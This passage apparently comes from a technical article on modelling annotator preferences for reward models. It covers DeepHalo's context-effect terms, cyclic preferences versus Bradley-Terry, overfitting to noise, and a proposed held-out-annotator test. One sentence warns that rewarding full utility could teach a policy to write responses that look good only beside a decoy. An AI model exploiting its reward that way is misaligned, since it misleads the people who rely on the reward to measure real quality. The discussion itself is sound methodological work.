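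In *DeepHalo*, Zhang and colleagues learn these effects with a neural network. They write the utility of response A, when annotators see A, B and C, as

u(A) = v(A) + v(A; B) + v(A; C) + v(A; B, C)

The first term is A's value without context. The next two are the changes that B and C each make to it, and the last is their joint effect, which is needed to model a compromise effect. The term v(A; B) is positive when B is a decoy that helps A and negative when B is a close substitute that takes some of A's appeal.

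With four responses on screen, each response has eight such terms, and the number doubles with every response added. DeepHalo limits the number of terms by building the interactions in layers. Each layer summarizes all the responses on screen and uses the summary to adjust each response's representation. One layer allows effects from single responses, and a second allows effects from two responses together. Researchers can therefore include decoy effects and leave out more complicated ones.

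Zhang and colleagues mention reward alignment as a use for choice models, but applying DeepHalo to annotators' choices would require data in which the same response appears in different, randomly chosen sets. If everyone sees the same four responses to a prompt, ordinary scores can match their choices exactly, even if context affected those choices. Community Alignment records choices from four responses, so a follow-up could replace one response in some of its sets and measure how the other three responses' shares change.

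Pairwise choices alone can't show whether a cyclic part of the preferences comes from context or from some other cause. When annotators see only A and B, the context terms add v(A; B) − v(B; A) to the log-odds of choosing A. This quantity changes sign when A and B swap places, just as GPM's formula does.

A context model could be most useful for removing context effects. Users usually see one response at a time, so a policy should probably maximize v(A), the value without context. Rewarding the full utility could teach the policy to write responses that look good only beside a decoy.

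### Real cycles or noise?

The main objection to these models is that they can learn cycles that are only noise. Suppose annotators are indifferent between A, B and C, and the developers collect one label for each pair. The labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. When they do, Bradley-Terry gives all three responses the same score and correctly predicts 50% for every pair. GPM can fit the cycle with vectors 120 degrees apart. At the scale Zhang and colleagues used in training, the predicted log-odds would be 8.7, and the average loss on new judgments would be 4.3 instead of Bradley-Terry's 0.69.

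The objection is that even a small GPM can fit a cycle in its labels, which a Bradley-Terry network can't do at any size. The number of parameters doesn't explain this difference, since the GPM's extra outputs are tiny compared with the rest of the network. Sharing one network across prompts should limit overfitting to random cycles, because a random cycle on one prompt doesn't help predict the labels on another.

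Statisticians have developed ways to constrain such models. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, limit the complexity of the whole table of log-odds and report better predictions than Bradley-Terry on real data. Singh and Davidov first test whether scores alone fit the data, then add cycles only where they seem necessary. Their method suits a small set of items with many comparisons of every pair, which preference datasets rarely contain.

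These models are also less predictable to fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model that allows intransitive preferences can have a concave log-likelihood, so fitting can stop at a solution that is not the best one. Neural reward models already lack concavity, but this result is another reason to repeat any comparison between models with several random seeds.

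A test on held-out annotators could show whether the cycles are real. Developers could collect three responses to each of 500 prompts and have 20 people judge every pair, which would take 30,000 judgments. They would put half the annotators in one group and half in the other. For each prompt and group, they would calculate

D = P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) − the same sum under the best Bradley-Terry fit

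For Condorcet's groups, D is 0.5. If D is only noise, its values in the two groups will be unrelated, so their product will average about zero. A real cyclic part will tend to have the same sign in both groups, so the average product will be positive. With ten judgments per pair in each group, noise gives D a standard deviation of about 0.27 when responses are close. Averaging the product over 500 prompts should still reveal a typical D of about 0.08.

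A positive result would show that Bradley-Terry misses something repeatable, but not that HRC is the right replacement. The developers would then train several models on one group's judgments and compare their log loss on the other group's:

- a regularized Bradley-Terry model
- a mixed model with a few types of annotator
- HRC, with and without its cyclic term

They should also test the models on new prompts, since a policy will mostly generate responses that no annotator has judged. If the cyclic term lowers the loss for new people on old prompts but not on new prompts, it has learned real facts about particular responses, but those facts won't help train a policy. If the mixed model does as well as HRC, differences in taste are a sufficient explanation. Showing that individual preferences are cyclic would still require repeated judgments by one person, as described earlier.
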